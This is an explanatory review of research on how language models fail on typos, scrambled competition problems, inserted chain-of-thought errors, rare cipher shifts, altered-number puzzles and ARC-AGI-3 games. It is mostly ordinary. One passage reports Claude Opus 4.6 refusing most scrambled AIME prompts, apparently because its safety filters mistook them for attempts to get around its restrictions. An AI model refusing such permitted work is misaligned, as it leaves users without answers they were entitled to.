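To choose the original questions, Kelly and colleagues tried each candidate four times on each of five earlier models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They also required that the task be easy to explain and that a failure by an advanced model look absurd. Because the questions were selected this way, the exam does not show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

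Some questions may have passed this filter by chance and be no harder than many that the researchers rejected. If each of the five models had a 2% chance of getting a question wrong each time, 20 answers would include at least one wrong one about a third of the time. But questions that reliably caused failures were much more likely to pass, so the exam as a whole is still harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be.

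The filter may also affect the ranking. Two of the five earlier models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If a company's newer models share weaknesses with its older ones, the exam will contain somewhat more questions that are difficult for Google's and Anthropic's models. The size of this effect is uncertain because all five were older than the leading models in the results.

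The questions are also not quite as easy for people as the name suggests. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every original question correctly, but they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored higher. People probably make different mistakes from the models, such as losing count or misreading an instruction, and might avoid most of them by taking more care.

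#### What the families reveal about wording

The questions in a family are closely related but are not paraphrases, so some may be harder than others. For example, twelve mugs in a picture may be harder to count than seven. As in τ-bench, the score also includes run-to-run variation, so a low score does not show that the wording caused it.

To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would need more families in which only the wording changes. Calderon and colleagues' two phrasings come closer to this, and their average results were stable. The exam's results are compatible with theirs, since a model can be insensitive to phrasing on average and still make occasional mistakes on particular tasks.

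#### More reasoning on text and on images

Most of the remaining mistakes involve pictures. Rojas reports that 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image and the rest are text only. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%. The models therefore failed on prompts with images at roughly twice the rate they failed on text-only prompts, or more if some of the other errors also came from prompts with images.

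Kelly and colleagues found that additional reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. This is plausible because a model asked about the third letter of a word can write the word out letter by letter and check its answer. But if it has misread the color of a letter on the neon sign, its reasoning starts from the wrong color, and further steps are unlikely to correct the error unless the model can examine the picture again.

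## Tests with misspelled, scrambled or interrupted text

A model may misread a misspelled word and then correctly solve the wrong problem, just as it can after misreading a picture. It may also read the problem correctly and make a mistake later. Final answers alone are not enough to distinguish these failures, but comparing different kinds of damage can help. Typing errors and scrambled letters make a prompt harder to read, whereas an error inserted into a chain of thought leaves the question intact.

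### Typing errors

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested two kinds of typing error. Keyboard noise replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, so "explains" becomes "expkains". A swap exchanges two neighboring letters, so "melted" becomes "meltde". In the main tests, 10% of the words contained one such error. For comparison, the researchers also tested fillers such as "um", which lengthen a prompt without damaging its words.

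A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model solved 84.5% of clean GSM8K problems. Its accuracy fell to 70.6% with keyboard noise and 56.9% with swaps, but was still 84.0% with fillers. Zhu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, with thinking on and off. The table shows its average accuracy (%) across GSM8K and three other question sets, one each on short passages, everyday physics and likely continuations of a text.

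| Mode | Clean | Keyboard noise | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| Thinking | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes the damage worse by carrying an early misreading through more steps. The evidence for this is thin, because they used only 100 questions from each dataset. If standard and extended reasoning made mistakes independently, the 5.7-point gap between them under keyboard noise would have a standard error of about 3 points. Results on single datasets are even noisier. For example, GPT-5.4 in standard mode scored 3 points higher on one dataset with swaps than without them.

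GPT-4o did not show the same pattern, as keyboard noise lowered its average accuracy by about 5 points with or without chain-of-thought prompting. The results are stronger evidence that extended reasoning failed to protect GPT-5.4 from typing errors than that it made those errors more harmful.

*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents that use software tools. In most of its scenarios, thinking models were less robust to noise than non-thinking ones. The study attributes this to training data that developers had cleaned of noise, which would make it a case of training-distribution mismatch.

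Larger models are less affected by some errors. Keyboard noise lowered the GSM8K score of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters by only 1 point, but swaps lowered it by 13. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that size alone did not remove the weakness to Korean typing errors, which break up the blocks that represent syllables. The effect of errors also depends on the test. In *LANTERN* (2026), typing errors steadily lowered accuracy on MMLU but had no clear effect on the harder GPQA, perhaps because the models answered fewer GPQA questions correctly to begin with.

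#### Errors that change the problem

Zhu and colleagues say the typing errors they introduced preserve the meaning, but some fell on numbers. Swapping digits can turn 48 into 84, and then an answer marked wrong may be right for the new problem. Neither a person nor a model could work out the original number if it appears only once.

The researchers measured this effect on GSM8K problems that four open models had solved in clean form. When swaps affected a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when they did not. Changed problems therefore account for part of the measured loss, but a good deal of it has other causes.

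The same flaw affects GPT-5.4's largest loss from swaps, a fall from 96% to 73% on GSM8K in thinking mode. It does not explain the keyboard-noise results on other datasets well, because few answers there depend on an exact number. With keyboard noise, thinking mode lost 19 points on the passage questions and 23 on the continuations.

#### From a typo to a wrong answer

The proposed mechanism begins with how a program divides text into tokens. A common word such as "problem" is usually a single token. No token exists for "porblem", so the program might split it into "por", "ble" and "m". The token for "problem" appears often in the model's training data, but these three pieces rarely appear in a row.

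The fragments then affect attention, the calculation by which a model combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model scores the tokens before it and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, so any weight on the fragments is unavailable to the rest of the prompt. Zhu and colleagues call this attention diversion. In one GSM8K problem, keyboard noise increased the length from 48 tokens to 63, and the fragments received 67% of the attention in some middle layers of a Llama model. The model's answer changed from the correct answer, 14, to 4.

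The averages fit this account less well. With swaps in 10% of words, the fragments received 31% of the attention in the Qwen model but only 10%, about an even share, in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Yet both models lost about 28 points on GSM8K. Reducing the attention to unusual tokens also lowered the Llama model's score by up to 31 points, so the fragments probably help it recover the intended words.

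To separate the two steps, Zhu and colleagues ran models on GSM8K problems with swaps and restored parts of the calculation from the clean versions. They restored the content by replacing the lists of numbers that represent the fragments with those of the original tokens, and they restored the attention by imposing the scores recorded on the clean prompt. The table shows what percentage of the lost accuracy each change recovered. A negative figure means accuracy fell further.

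| Restored | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41 | −25 | −59 | −164 |
| Content only | 56 | 25 | −27 | 21 |
| Both | 71 | 54 | 45 | −50 |

The swaps had lowered the Llama model's score by 34 points. Restoring both parts recovered about 24 of them, while restoring attention alone lowered the score by another 14. Zhu and colleagues argue that correct attention is useless when it leads to the wrong content, so a repair has to fix both at once.

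The figures are rough because each condition had only 100 questions, and the Qwen result for restoring both is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Restoring the content also puts back any numbers that the swaps changed, so some of the recovery comes from undoing a change to the problem. Attention scores copied from a different prompt may also disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to typing errors.

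Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the first step more cleanly in *Broken Tokens?* by splitting ordinary words into unusual sequences of tokens without changing any letters. When they split the whole prompt into single characters, the GSM8K accuracy of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell 16 points, from 82% to 66%. The model lost 28 points in Zhu and colleagues' test, where only a tenth of the words had errors. The two studies used different prompts, but the contrast suggests that wrong letters do harm beyond producing unusual tokens.

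One of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons supports this. Simulated scanning errors split words into more pieces than swaps did, but they lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's GSM8K accuracy only from 95% to 91%, while swaps lowered it to 79%. The researchers suggest that the pieces produced by scanning errors are more familiar to the model.

Correcting the prompt before the model answered it often failed. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the loss from keyboard noise on the passage questions but made the results with swaps worse, because it sometimes chose the wrong word. When the smaller Llama model rewrote the prompts itself, accuracy on the passage questions fell from 73% to 13% because it changed facts that the questions depended on.

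### Scrambled competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. A program can exactly reverse each transformation, so the underlying problem stays the same. Three change words, for example by adding "not not" before an adjective. Three mix in a second problem line by line, word by word or letter by letter. Three reverse the order of sentences, words or letters, and four arrange the text in a grid.

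Two of the grids follow a snake pattern. The phrase "Find the least prime" could look like this in a horizontal snake:

```
Find the l
emirp tsae
```

The first row runs from left to right and the second from right to left. A vertical snake runs down the first column, up the second, and so on:

```
Fe pr
ihl i
ntetm
d ase
```

The prompt explains the rule, except for the double negatives, which need no explanation. The model has to recover the original text, which a person could do with pen and paper, and then solve the problem.

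The leading closed models did well on the 13 transformations. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open models had average losses as high as 54%. All the models did fairly well with changed words, but two of the open models solved no problems when the letters of two problems alternated.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, mostly because it refused to answer. It declined most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions. A refusal is a failure for the user, but it doesn't show whether Claude could have read or solved the problem.

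The limit on response length also complicates the results, because Golikov and colleagues counted any response that reached 32,000 tokens as wrong. Nvidia's 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model solved none of the problems written around the edge of a rectangle, but its responses averaged 27,000 tokens, so many of them probably reached the limit. The limit cannot explain every failure. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 13,000 tokens on the vertical snake, so at most about 40% of its responses can have reached the limit, but only about 1% were correct.

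Many of the drops in accuracy probably come from models misreading the text. On the 2024 problems, Gemini solved 99% in the horizontal snake and 65% in the vertical one, although the mathematics was identical. If a model has to recover a 400-character problem letter by letter and places each character correctly 99.9% of the time, it recovers the full text correctly about 67% of the time (0.999^400). At 99% per character, the figure is about 2%. Some wrong letters may be harmless, but a wrong digit usually isn't. Grading the recovered text separately from the answer would show how often the model failed to recover the problem correctly.

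Extended reasoning does not always help with tasks that depend on individual letters. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested two models on such tasks, including one about palindromes, with thinking on and off. Thinking made almost no difference to a Gemma 4 model on tasks it already did nearly perfectly. A Qwen3.6 model did better without thinking when the prompt included one example. On an AIME problem, however, the model still needs to reason after it has recovered the text.

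### Several problems in one prompt

Unscrambling a problem can take thousands of tokens, which remain in the model's context when it starts on the mathematics. Golikov and colleagues tested whether earlier working interferes with later reasoning by putting several AIME problems in one prompt and grading only the last. The text was undamaged, so difficulty in reading it could not explain a drop in accuracy.

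All five open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem when they had to solve others first. The closed models were less affected. Golikov and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' attention to the earlier problems and their solutions. In the models they examined, this earlier text received 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers during work on the fourth problem.

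That share is not obviously large. If the four problems took up similar amounts of text, the first three would receive at least three quarters of the attention if it were spread evenly. The models therefore mostly ignored the earlier working. The researchers did not test whether the remaining attention caused the errors.

Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, found a similar decline in a test that graded every problem in the prompt. With two to five problems per prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 82% to 52%. On the much easier GSM8K, it stayed at 96% even with up to 12 problems per prompt. Raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made little difference, so lack of space was probably not the main cause.

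Pan and colleagues blame the drop in accuracy on prompts with several problems on overthinking, in which a model writes long and repetitive reasoning even for simple problems. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters each solved 83.4% of a set of competition problems when they received them one at a time. With several problems per prompt, the model trained to reason briefly still solved 73%, while the other solved 42%. This result fits both overthinking and interference from earlier text, because shorter reasoning also leaves less text to interfere with the next problem. Deleting the earlier reasoning before the model starts the last problem would help separate the two explanations.

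### Errors inserted into a chain of thought

Other researchers leave the question unchanged and alter the reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first few steps of solutions to GSM8K problems and asked them to finish. Some of these partial solutions contained a wrong calculation, such as 42 + 14 = 54. In that example, GPT-4o-mini continued from 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

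Small models were much more likely to accept such errors. On 100 problems, a wrong calculation reduced the accuracy of Mistral's Ministral 3B from 80% to 22%. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell only from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unaffected. Changing units, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 8 points. Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution about that result, because many questions do not specify a unit, so an answer in seconds may be correct.

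These models were continuing a solution that someone else had written. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) instead altered each model's own reasoning. They tested nine open reasoning models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve. They cut each chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and in most tests changed only the last step before the cut. The changes included a false mathematical claim, random letters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the start of an unrelated chain of thought. The model then wrote eight separate continuations of the altered text.

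On nearly all problems, most models still got the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts. The smallest model recovered least often, and early disturbances did more harm than late ones. After an inserted paragraph about slavery, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and resumed solving it. The results were similar for science and logic problems.

Recovery can take many more tokens, however. The Wikipedia paragraph made the chain of thought 53% to 665% longer, depending on the model, not counting the paragraph itself. An incorrect reasoning step made it 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models. A user who sees only the answer would not see the extra reasoning, but would wait longer and pay for more tokens.

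Accuracy fell most consistently when von Recum and colleagues paraphrased all the reasoning up to the cut without changing its content. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, often with words such as "wait". The paraphrases removed much of this doubt, and only about 8% of the sentences that followed expressed any. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter chains. This resembles prompt sensitivity, but the changed wording is in the chain of thought. By comparison, average results did not differ significantly between Calderon and colleagues' two phrasings of clean questions.

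Expressions of doubt may help models recover, but adding them had a modest effect. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after an unrelated chain of thought raised the recovery rate by 7 to 21 percentage points. After other disturbances, the average gain was about 3 points or less. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) likewise found that expressions of uncertainty steered four ordinary language models away from wrong lines of reasoning, but those models corrected fewer than 40% of errors even when the researchers identified the error's location.

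A model's visible reasoning does not always show how it recovers from an error. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted a false calculation at the start of the reasoning. On GSM8K problems, three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs usually reasoned to a wrong conclusion, but the reply that followed was correct in 55% to 78% of cases. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters more often corrected the error openly, in 43% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on harder problems.

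Phan and colleagues conclude that the models can detect some errors without mentioning them. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question, leaving the models only the faulty reasoning. This suggests that the models weren't simply ignoring that reasoning and solving the problem again in the reply.

Models were much worse at recovering from their own mistakes that remained at the end of their reasoning. When Phan and colleagues inserted no error and the reasoning still reached a wrong conclusion on a GSM8K problem, the reply was correct in only about 5% to 11% of cases, depending on the model. A model that can normally solve a problem has the knowledge to reject a false calculation that a researcher inserts, but a model that makes its own mistake may lack the knowledge to notice it.

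## Tests with changed numbers and rarer versions of a task

Even when a prompt contains no typing errors or inserted mistakes, a model may fail because its training data contained few tasks like it. Since that data is usually secret, researchers compare two versions of a task that need the same logic, and use public text to estimate which version is more common. If a model does worse on the rarer version, and nothing else makes that version harder, the likely cause is a mismatch with the training distribution.

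The second condition is difficult to meet. The rarer version may involve harder arithmetic, or the training data may have included the common version with its answer.

### The same cipher with two shifts

Shift ciphers suit this kind of test because the rule is simple. Decoding a message means subtracting the shift from each letter's position in the alphabet and adding 26 if the result is zero or less. The word "coin" becomes PBVA with a shift of 13 and OAUZ with a shift of 12. The table shows how to decode both.

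| Shift | C | O | I | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | P: 16 − 13 = 3 | B: 2 − 13 + 26 = 15 | V: 22 − 13 = 9 | A: 1 − 13 + 26 = 14 |
| 12 | O: 15 − 12 = 3 | A: 1 − 12 + 26 = 15 | U: 21 − 12 = 9 | Z: 26 − 12 = 14 |

The two shift ciphers differ only in the number subtracted, but 13 is by far the more common shift in Internet text. The rule also treats each letter separately, so it works just as well when the answer is not a word. For example, PAVB decodes to CNIO with a shift of 13.

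A model that moves letters in the wrong direction still gets the right answer with a shift of 13, because 13 is half of the alphabet's 26 letters and moving 13 places forward or back gives the same letter. With a shift of 12, the same mistake turns OAUZ into AMGL instead of COIN.

McCoy and colleagues gave such ciphers to a preview version of o1 in 2024. Its accuracy was 47% when the answers were the least probable text and 92% when they were the most probable. It also tended to be more accurate on probable answers when it decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists of words or swapped certain words with the ones before them. In all four tasks, it tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

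The researchers also compared common and rare versions of five tasks. The pairs included the two shifts above, sorting words in alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order, and forming an acronym from the first or second letter of each word. Older models did much worse on the rare version of at least some tasks, whereas o1 scored about the same on both versions.

However, high scores can hide a difference in error rates. Suppose a model gets one letter in 10,000 wrong with a common cipher and two with a rare one. It would decode 99.7% and 99.4% of 30-letter messages without error, and few tests could detect the gap. For 3,000-letter messages, the figures would be 74% and 55%.

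To avoid this ceiling effect, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder without changing the rules. They gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", so it had to compare later letters, and it then did better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. On the ciphers, o1 did about equally well with the common and rarer shifts when the answer was very probable text, but better with the common shift when the answer was less probable.

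Rare versions sometimes took more reasoning even when accuracy was nearly the same. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but used far more tokens on the rare one. Token use also differed greatly between the two shift ciphers, but hardly at all within the other three pairs.

### Ciphers and later reasoning models

The earlier study by Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy found a similar pattern in models that wrote out a chain of thought without being trained as reasoning models. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that GPT-4 and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model did well on the common shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and less well on others.

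Chen and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning training later removed most of the gap in accuracy between common and less common shifts. They tested 25 seven-letter strings at each of the 25 possible shifts, or 625 in all. With a simple prompt, the 405-billion-parameter Llama model decoded 44% and GPT-4o 80%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, decoded 94% to 98%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. At the highest setting it made ten errors. Even if all ten were on the 22 less common shifts, its accuracy on those would still be about 98%.

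All these strings were highly probable text, so the test does not show whether o3-mini shared o1's difficulty with improbable answers. When Chen and colleagues prompted o3-mini to identify a strategy first, its score at the highest setting fell to 25%. They attribute this to answers in the wrong format, so the fall probably reflects the grading more than the model's ability to decode.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) allows a similar comparison because it includes Atbash, a cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. Atbash is about as simple as a shift cipher but rarer in training text. The reasoning model o4-mini did much better on it than GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better still without extended reasoning, so a model can also handle a rare cipher in other ways. Models struggled with the Bacon cipher, which is also rare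 and makes a message about eight times as long in tokens. Either property could explain the failures.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tested more directly whether models prefer some cipher shifts over others. They gave three small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced each one. Random strings contain no evidence for any shift, so an unbiased model would consider all 26 shifts, including 0, equally likely. All three models favored some shifts, and each had its own pattern. But the answers were numbers, so the models may have preferred certain numbers regardless of how common the ciphers are.

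Nobody appears to have repeated the o1 tests on the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear how much improbable answers still lower their accuracy.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the wording of a puzzle called "Alice in Wonderland" and changes only its numbers. Suppose Alice has four brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is three, because he has Alice's two sisters plus Alice herself. The number of brothers doesn't matter, and the answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters.

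The researchers wrote four versions of the task with different numbers, none above seven, and ran each at least 30 times per prompt. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. The pattern held under all three prompts, including one that asked the model to think carefully. With 60 runs of each version, chance cannot explain such a gap. Among the models without reasoning training, GPT-4o had the highest average, at 59%, and most scored below 40%.

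Some wrong methods give the right answer by luck. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, each brother has three sisters, so a model that mistakenly reports the number of brothers will still answer correctly. Nezhurina and colleagues read the weaker models' working and corrected for such cases.

They also asked easier questions about the same families, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. The second question has the same answer as the original puzzle. The models did well on these questions, and most of the variation between versions disappeared. The models could evidently read the numbers, add them and recognise Alice as a girl, so the difficulty lay in combining these steps.

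The researchers tested reasoning models on less widely known puzzles with the same kind of answer. One replaces the siblings with male and female friends. The table compares some of the models' accuracy (%) on this puzzle with their scores on the 2024 AIME.

| Model | 2024 AIME | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 58.8 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 52.9 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0 | 7.0 |
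| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 0.3 |

Across three such puzzles, most reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters averaged 30% to 60%, while the largest models without reasoning training stayed well below 20%. Extended reasoning therefore helped a lot, but accuracy on the friends puzzle still varied strongly with the numbers, as much in models trained with reinforcement learning as in those trained only to imitate worked examples. The exceptions were o1-preview and o3-mini, which averaged above 70% with little variation between versions.

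The score of 0.3% is strange for a model that solves most AIME problems. Occasional slips would not lower a score that far. The model may have misread the puzzle in the same way every time, or the grading program may have missed its answers.

Nezhurina and colleagues did not measure how often each combination of numbers occurs in text, so their results show that accuracy depended on the numbers, but not that the rarer combinations caused the failures. They also acknowledge that their set of variations is small.

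#### Problems that models may have seen

The original puzzle became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, solved nearly all versions of it, including one about Bob instead of Alice. But it did badly on an unpublished puzzle involving both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original puzzle was in the model's training data.

To test whether this was plausible, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy on most versions rose from near zero to near 100%, and it also learned to solve the version about Bob, but it still did poorly on the puzzle with both characters. Claude's results follow the same pattern, although this doesn't prove that Claude had seen the puzzle. The puzzle with both characters may also be somewhat harder.

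Contamination of this kind makes the common version of a task look easier than it is. It can also make a limitation seem to disappear when a new model has been trained on an old test. The researchers could not rule out contamination for o1-preview and o3-mini, whose training data are secret.

### School problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates and generated new variants from them to test whether high scores on the originals reflected stable reasoning. Nezhurina and colleagues do not consider the results conclusive evidence that strong models break down, since GPT-4o and even an 8-billion-parameter Llama model handled the variants well.

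Writing templates by hand takes a lot of work. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract the formula from each problem and propose new numbers, while a program calculated the new answer. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 48/2 = 72. In the changed version, she sells to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, for a total of 30 + 30/5 = 36.

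Barker and colleagues kept the new numbers small, since large ones would make the arithmetic harder. The two versions were still not exactly equal, because dividing by five may be harder than halving, and "a fifth as many" is probably a rarer phrase than "half as many".

They started from 2,000 GSM8K problems and kept only those that GPT-OSS, the strongest of their three models, had answered correctly. After automatic checks, 732 changed problems remained. The table shows accuracy (%) on each set.

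| Model | 2,000 original problems | 732 changed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 81.4 | 74.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion) | 83.0 | 80.6 |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 94.3 | 87.8 |

Barker and colleagues report accuracy drops of 12 to 26 points. They measure these from 100% because GPT-OSS had solved all the originals, but the other two models may not have. Measured from each model's accuracy on the 2,000 originals, the drops are only 2 to 7 points.

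These smaller figures are probably too low, because problems that GPT-OSS can solve are easier than average. The effect of this selection is visible on MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of simpler problems, where every model scored higher on the changed problems than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went from 88% to 97% on MAWPS. New numbers are unlikely to have made the problems so much easier, so most of the rise must come from leaving out problems that GPT-OSS got wrong or that failed the checks.

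The real effect on GSM8K therefore probably lies between the two sets of figures. To measure it, researchers would need to run each model several times on the original versions of the same 732 problems. Even GPT-OSS might not get them all right again, since it may have solved some by luck the first time.

Faulty questions may account for part of the remaining drop. If a GSM8K problem mentions the same quantity twice and only one mention is changed, the problem contradicts itself. Barker and colleagues checked for such errors and rejected about three fifths of the GSM8K candidates, but they acknowledge that some faults may remain. They also note that some long responses may have been cut off or misread by the grading program.

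### Historical ciphers solved in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said AI had cracked most of them since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*. No one had published these solutions, so the models could not have memorised them.

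One was an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* describes a text of about 1,300 signs, of 155 kinds, in which several kinds can stand for the same common letter of the alphabet. Carter Church, an engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an image of the letter and a single prompt. The model transcribed the signs and found a historian's partial key on the web that no one had connected with this letter. The key gave the meanings of 33 kinds of sign, which made up about a third of the text. The model then helped build a program to work out the others, according to Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026). The model ran for about six hours.

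GPT-6 Astra also broke a message encrypted with Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. According to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Another Historic Cipher Falls to AI*, the model guessed that the message contained a repeated place name, then wrote software to simulate the machine and search for the right settings.

These successes are compatible with the o1 results because the conditions were very different. GPT-6 Astra could use a program to apply a rule to every letter, and a program is as accurate with a rare rule as with a common one. McCoy and colleagues suggested in 2024 that running code might overcome the effects they found. GPT-6 Astra could also try many keys and discard the failures, since a wrong key almost always produces gibberish. Solving a historical cipher requires only one success among many attempts, as in pass@k, whereas the o1 tests measured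 average accuracy.

A preference for probable text may even help here. Most historical messages are ordinary sentences, so a model that favors fluent text will tend to favor the right solution.

Such a preference does not always lead a model to invent fluent text. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model solved two lines of 32 numbers each, published in 1653 by the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart. Each number points to a word in one of 32 short passages in the same book, and the first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for Charles II. A fixed rule is very unlikely to turn 64 numbers into a rhyming couplet by chance, although Bruce Schneier, who writes Schneier on Security, was unsure in September whether the solution was correct.

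Claude then solved most of a longer cipher by Urquhart. Nine letters came out as CONERTHTO, and Claude reported them as unreadable instead of substituting a plausible phrase. GPT-4 had made such a substitution when it changed "Annathon" to "Annabeth".

The solved ciphers are not a random sample. Jaff had spent months trying to get other leading models to solve one, and told Claude to avoid the hardest. GPT-6 Astra picked the Enigma message that looked most promising. Church told Live Science that cryptographers could easily have cracked the 1809 letter if they had found the time. Without a count of failed attempts, the success rate on these ciphers can't be calculated or compared with the rate on common ones. The messages were new to the models, but the general methods for attacking such ciphers have been in print for decades.

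Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years, because there is less relevant data to help a model. His website, Cryptiana (2026), also describes a simple but unfamiliar cipher that encodes letters as powers of successive prime numbers. "CAB" uses the third, first and second letters of the alphabet, so it becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600. To decode it, the reader factors 600 and turns the exponents back into letters.

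Tomokiyo wrote in February 2026 that an AI had failed to decode a word in this cipher. He did not name the model, and newer ones may well succeed. The coded word was a 36-digit number, so the arithmetic may have caused the failure. A fairer test would encode the same messages in a well-known cipher and a newly invented one with equally difficult arithmetic, let the model use code for both, and count every failure.

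## Results on unfamiliar tasks over time

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to be unlike anything in a model's training data, whereas a rare cipher shift is still a version of a task that models know. The ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026 and has tested major new models on it since. Every leading model scored below 1% that month. By December, one had scored 100% in a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and the best score without this setup was 81%.

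### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, each with several levels. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. A model receives the grid as text and is told little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win.

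In one game, cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player must work out that turning the container the right way before dipping it reproduces a pattern in the top-left corner. Later levels of a game combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The developers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players need only basic notions of objects, shapes, physics and things that pursue goals. As a practical test of novelty, they considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs.

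Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. The foundation therefore says people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

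Of the games, 25 are public, and the other 110 are secret, harder and deliberately different from the public ones. Official scores come only from secret games, because a developer who knows a game can write a program to win it. The foundation itself released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

### The efficiency score

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as on whether it wins. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the testers who finished it. The foundation divides this baseline by the model's number of actions and squares the result:

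level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the score is (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. A model that takes 20 actions scores 25%. Without the square, the scores would be 10% and 50%. Reasoning does not count as an action, so a model can reason about each move for any length of time without penalty.

The 1% score cannot occur in official runs, because the foundation stops a model at five times the human action count. A model that needed 100 actions would reach the limit at 50 and score nothing for the level. The lowest possible score for a finished level is about 4%.

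Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first makes up 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15 and the last 5/15. A model that finishes the first two levels at human pace and then gets stuck scores 20% for the game. If it takes twice as many actions as a person on those two levels, it scores 5%. A model would score 0.5% across 55 games if all it did was finish the easy first level, at human pace, in about four of them.

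### Scores from March to December

The table shows official scores (%) under two types of harness, the program that feeds a model each frame, keeps its notes and carries out its moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, using the developer's own system.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
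|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2 | – |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
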